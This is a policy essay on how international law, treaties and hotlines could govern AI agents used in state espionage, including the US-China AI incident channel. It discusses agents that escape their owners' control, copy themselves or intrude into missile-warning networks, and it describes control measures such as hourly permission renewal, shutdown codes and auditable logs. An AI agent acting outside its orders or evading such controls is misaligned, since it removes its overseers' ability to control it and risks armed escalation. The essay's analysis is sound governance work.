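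Courts have had few chances to decide whether spying between states is lawful. In 2013 Australian intelligence officers seized papers from a lawyer for Timor-Leste, which was accusing Australia of bugging its government during negotiations over oil and gas. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia returned the papers, Timor-Leste dropped the case, and the court never ruled whether the spying was lawful.

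### When an agent exceeds its orders

The minister can't escape responsibility just by showing that nobody ordered her agent to enter a computer. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official role, even if they disobey instructions. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

The rules on state responsibility deal with people and institutions, and an AI agent is neither. The simplest reading is that the agent is a tool, so its acts are those of the intelligence service that released it. Otherwise a state could reduce its liability by removing human oversight. A state would have more room to deny responsibility if a private contractor ran the agent, because a state is generally responsible for a contractor's conduct only when it instructs, directs or controls that conduct.

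Responsibility also requires a breach of some obligation. Under the British view, the minister might not have breached one if the agent only copied files. She would probably owe compensation if it disabled a warning system. She could argue that events were beyond her control, but that defence fails when a state has accepted the risk, and after the incidents of 2026 no service can claim it didn't expect agents to act outside their instructions.

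The neighbour runs a legal risk too. A state may respond to an unlawful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, but if it blames the wrong state, the countermeasures are themselves unlawful.

### Keeping agents out of nuclear command and vital services

The policy researchers who introduced the term HACCA want states to affirm that norms against attacking nuclear command, critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply to AI agents. For nuclear command, the ban would have to cover intrusion as well as attack, because a state that finds an intruder in its warning network may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack.

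The neighbour could detect a breach by finding an agent in its own network, without inspecting anything belonging to the minister. But it would miss any agent that hid well enough, and it would have to work out whose agent it had found. Rivals might accept the ban anyway, because neither gains if the other panics and fires. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned similarly in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's missiles, because both wanted that spying to continue.

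To obey the ban, an agent has to know which systems are off limits, but states keep that secret. One partial solution is modeled on a 1988 agreement under which India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear installations every January and promise not to attack them. A similar list of computer networks could include a hundred satellite ground stations to avoid revealing which ones relay missile warnings. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also been developing a digital emblem to mark protected medical systems. An agent could check for a similar marker before it acts, but a state could also put the marker on an ordinary headquarters to keep spies out.

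The best-known existing commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the leaders affirmed. Their statement does not rule out an AI system that tells a president an attack is under way, or an AI agent that spies on the other side's satellites.

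A voluntary norm already exists for civilian services. In 2015 a group of UN experts from countries including the United States, Russia and China agreed that states should not conduct cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The norm does not cover an agent that damages a power station by accident, or one that gets into the station's systems and waits. A rule against entering such systems would cover both cases. Defenders could apply it fairly easily, because a water company has few secrets worth stealing, so a foreign intrusion there is unlikely to be ordinary spying.

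Such a rule would protect everybody's hospitals and electricity, but some states may not want it. Dubber and Lazar argue that threatening to cut off electricity, fuel or water is a powerful means of coercion, and that states will build military cyber agents partly to make that threat. A small state without nuclear weapons would give up more than a large one that has other ways to deter an attack.

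Wider diplomacy on military AI has produced principles but no rules about spying. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, but it mainly affirmed that international law applies and asked states for their views. A 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command passed even though the United States and Russia opposed it.

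### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous military systems modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Before the 1972 agreement, American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, use agreed signals and refrain from simulated attacks. It did not limit the size of either fleet, and ships could go on spying if they kept a safe distance. The two navies met every year to discuss complaints.

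Horowitz and Scharre were mainly concerned with machines that encounter each other physically, such as drones and ships. A similar agreement for networks could let agents read files but not alter them, limit how often an agent copies itself, and forbid automated defenders from breaking into foreign computers to pursue intruders. Victims could detect some violations by examining captured programs and their own records. Rivals might accept this more readily than a ban because they could keep spying.

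But warships fly flags, so when an American admiral complained about a particular Soviet destroyer at the annual meeting, his counterpart couldn't deny that it was Soviet. An intelligence service would have to complain about an agent of unknown origin to an official who would probably deny owning it. The meeting might still be useful if the official could go home and quietly fix the fault.

### Giving notice of a runaway agent

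A duty to give notice would cover an agent that has escaped its owner's control or entered a system it was supposed to avoid. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar duty in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of unexplained nuclear incidents, and of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The victim would discover a breach if it traced an agent and found that the owner had known about the incident but not reported it. States have a reason to comply because an explanation may be less damaging than what the victim would otherwise assume.

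A government can tell another government about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says Washington and Beijing would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia, a friendly government, about an intrusion the company had already found.

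The threshold also determines whether the duty covers spying. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a missile-warning network without damaging it would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, although it might be far more dangerous than the hospital attack.

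A hotline lets states send each other notices but doesn't oblige them to send or answer any. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents. China has been harder to reach. It declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

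An attempt to set up an AI channel between the United States and China failed in 2024. Four people who attended talks in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments enough for officials to explore reviving the idea.

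China and the United States discussed AI again during trade talks in September, in the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out that the announcement didn't specify who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. Before the summit, though, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. A government can report both without admitting to espionage, so the channel may work best for companies' agents and may leave out those run by intelligence services.

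A near-miss earlier in the year would also have been awkward to report. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command whose AI chatbot produced a report in the spring that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it didn't know about the matter.

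Huxiu suggests that this story prompted the agreement, because CNN published it two days before the September talks. The timing is weak evidence, since officials were already discussing a channel in May. The case is more useful for testing what the channel should cover. An AI error nearly caused an armed confrontation, even though no agent had escaped. To report the incident, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that a chatbot's error had almost led it to board a Chinese ship.

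The two governments had planned another exchange by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the account did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither side seems to have applied it to spying.

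The leaders' meeting was separate from the official dialogue. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date of the dialogue's next session as 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due on 24 November. There seems to be no public report that the session took place, so its outcome is unknown. A commentary linked to Chinese state television, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected it to cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what information to share. Huxiu reports that the main dispute is over who decides that an incident is serious, and that China doesn't want the United States to set the definition alone.

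### A call about an early-warning network

In the earlier example, the minister's agent strayed into the neighbour's missile-warning station while looking for fuel deliveries. If her service found this out from the agent's log forty minutes later, she could call the neighbour on a hotline, but she would still have to convince them that the intrusion was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

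She could say that a program belonging to her state entered the station at ten past two that morning, that nobody ordered it to, and that according to its log it copied radio traffic and changed nothing. She could add that it will shut down within the hour because her service has stopped renewing its permission to run, and that her missile forces are not on alert, which the neighbour can partly check by satellite. She should avoid asking the neighbour to disconnect the station, because an attacker would also want to disable part of its warning system.

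This message would seriously harm her service. The neighbour would learn that the agent came through its logistics network, close that route and search for other agents there. It would also learn that her agents need hourly permission, and could try to block that permission. She could protect these secrets by saying only that an intruder in the station is not part of an attack. But the neighbour couldn't check that, and if it hadn't found the agent yet, the message might frighten it into searching its whole nuclear command.

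States have explained intrusions as accidents before, sometimes truthfully. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States claimed that it was a weather research aircraft that had strayed. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, and Eisenhower admitted that the flight was espionage. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, another U-2 did stray into Soviet airspace after its pilot lost his way near the North Pole. Khrushchev complained that his side could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber, and Kennedy replied that he regretted the navigational error. In 2023 China said that its balloon over the United States was a weather craft that had blown off course. American officials came to think that it was a spy balloon but that it probably had blown off course.

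Only Kennedy's explanation was fully true, and it was also the easiest to give. His pilot had been collecting air samples from nuclear tests, so Kennedy could be honest without exposing an operation against the Soviet Union, but the minister would expose an operation by telling the truth.

### Whether the neighbour should believe her

A state planning an attack might make the same call to gain time. Suppose the neighbour finds the agent and puts the chance of a coming attack at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. A call changes those odds according to how much more or less likely the minister would be to make it if an attack were coming than if it were not.

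| Chance she calls if the agent strayed | Chance she calls if she plans to attack | Chance of attack after a call | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 11% | 27% |
| 90% | 25% | 6% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

If attackers call as often as honest states, the channel is useless. When honest states nearly always call, as in the second row, silence looks like evidence of an attack, even though the minister may be silent because her service hasn't noticed that its agent strayed. An agreement on notice should therefore make clear that a state might not know where all its agents are.

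The minister can make her call more convincing by giving up something that an attacker would want to keep. For example, she could send a code that shuts the agent down while the neighbour's engineers watch. If honest states would do this half the time and attackers only 5 percent of the time, the neighbour's estimate of the chance of an attack falls to about 2 percent. But an attacker with a second agent hidden elsewhere would lose little by shutting down the first, so the neighbour should still check its other warning systems.

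An intelligence service might be able to prove what an agent's orders were. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals for cryptographic identities and auditable logs that would show whose agent did what. A service could put a digital fingerprint of the original orders inside each agent. If a neighbouring state found the agent and a crisis followed, the service could send that state the orders. If they match the fingerprint, the service did not write them after the agent was found. But the match can't prove that the agent received no later orders, and the method works only if the service is willing to admit the agent is its own.

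Verifying an agreement before a crisis is even harder. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an intelligence service could show them a carefully limited agent and then run a different one. An agreement about where agents go and what they do there is therefore more realistic than one about how states build them, since a targeted state can at least examine its own network. It will catch only some violations, so a state should not rely on the agreement alone to protect anything whose loss would ruin it.

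The need for secrecy doesn't rule out warning a neighbouring state about an intelligence operation. Services deny operations to protect their sources and avoid embarrassment, but a private warning risks less embarrassment than a public confession. The two governments could agree in advance that a warning isn't a legal admission and that neither will publish it. The neighbour might publish it anyway, but it would then receive fewer warnings.

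The channel also has to be hard to imitate, since AI can fake a minister's voice. Written messages between fixed offices, with codes exchanged beforehand, are safer than a telephone call, and regular test messages would show that someone is there to answer. The two sides could practise on minor incidents involving companies' agents, where telling the truth carries little risk. If the minister has reported ten of those accurately, the neighbour has some reason to believe her about the ground station, unless it suspects that she was building trust in order to deceive it now.
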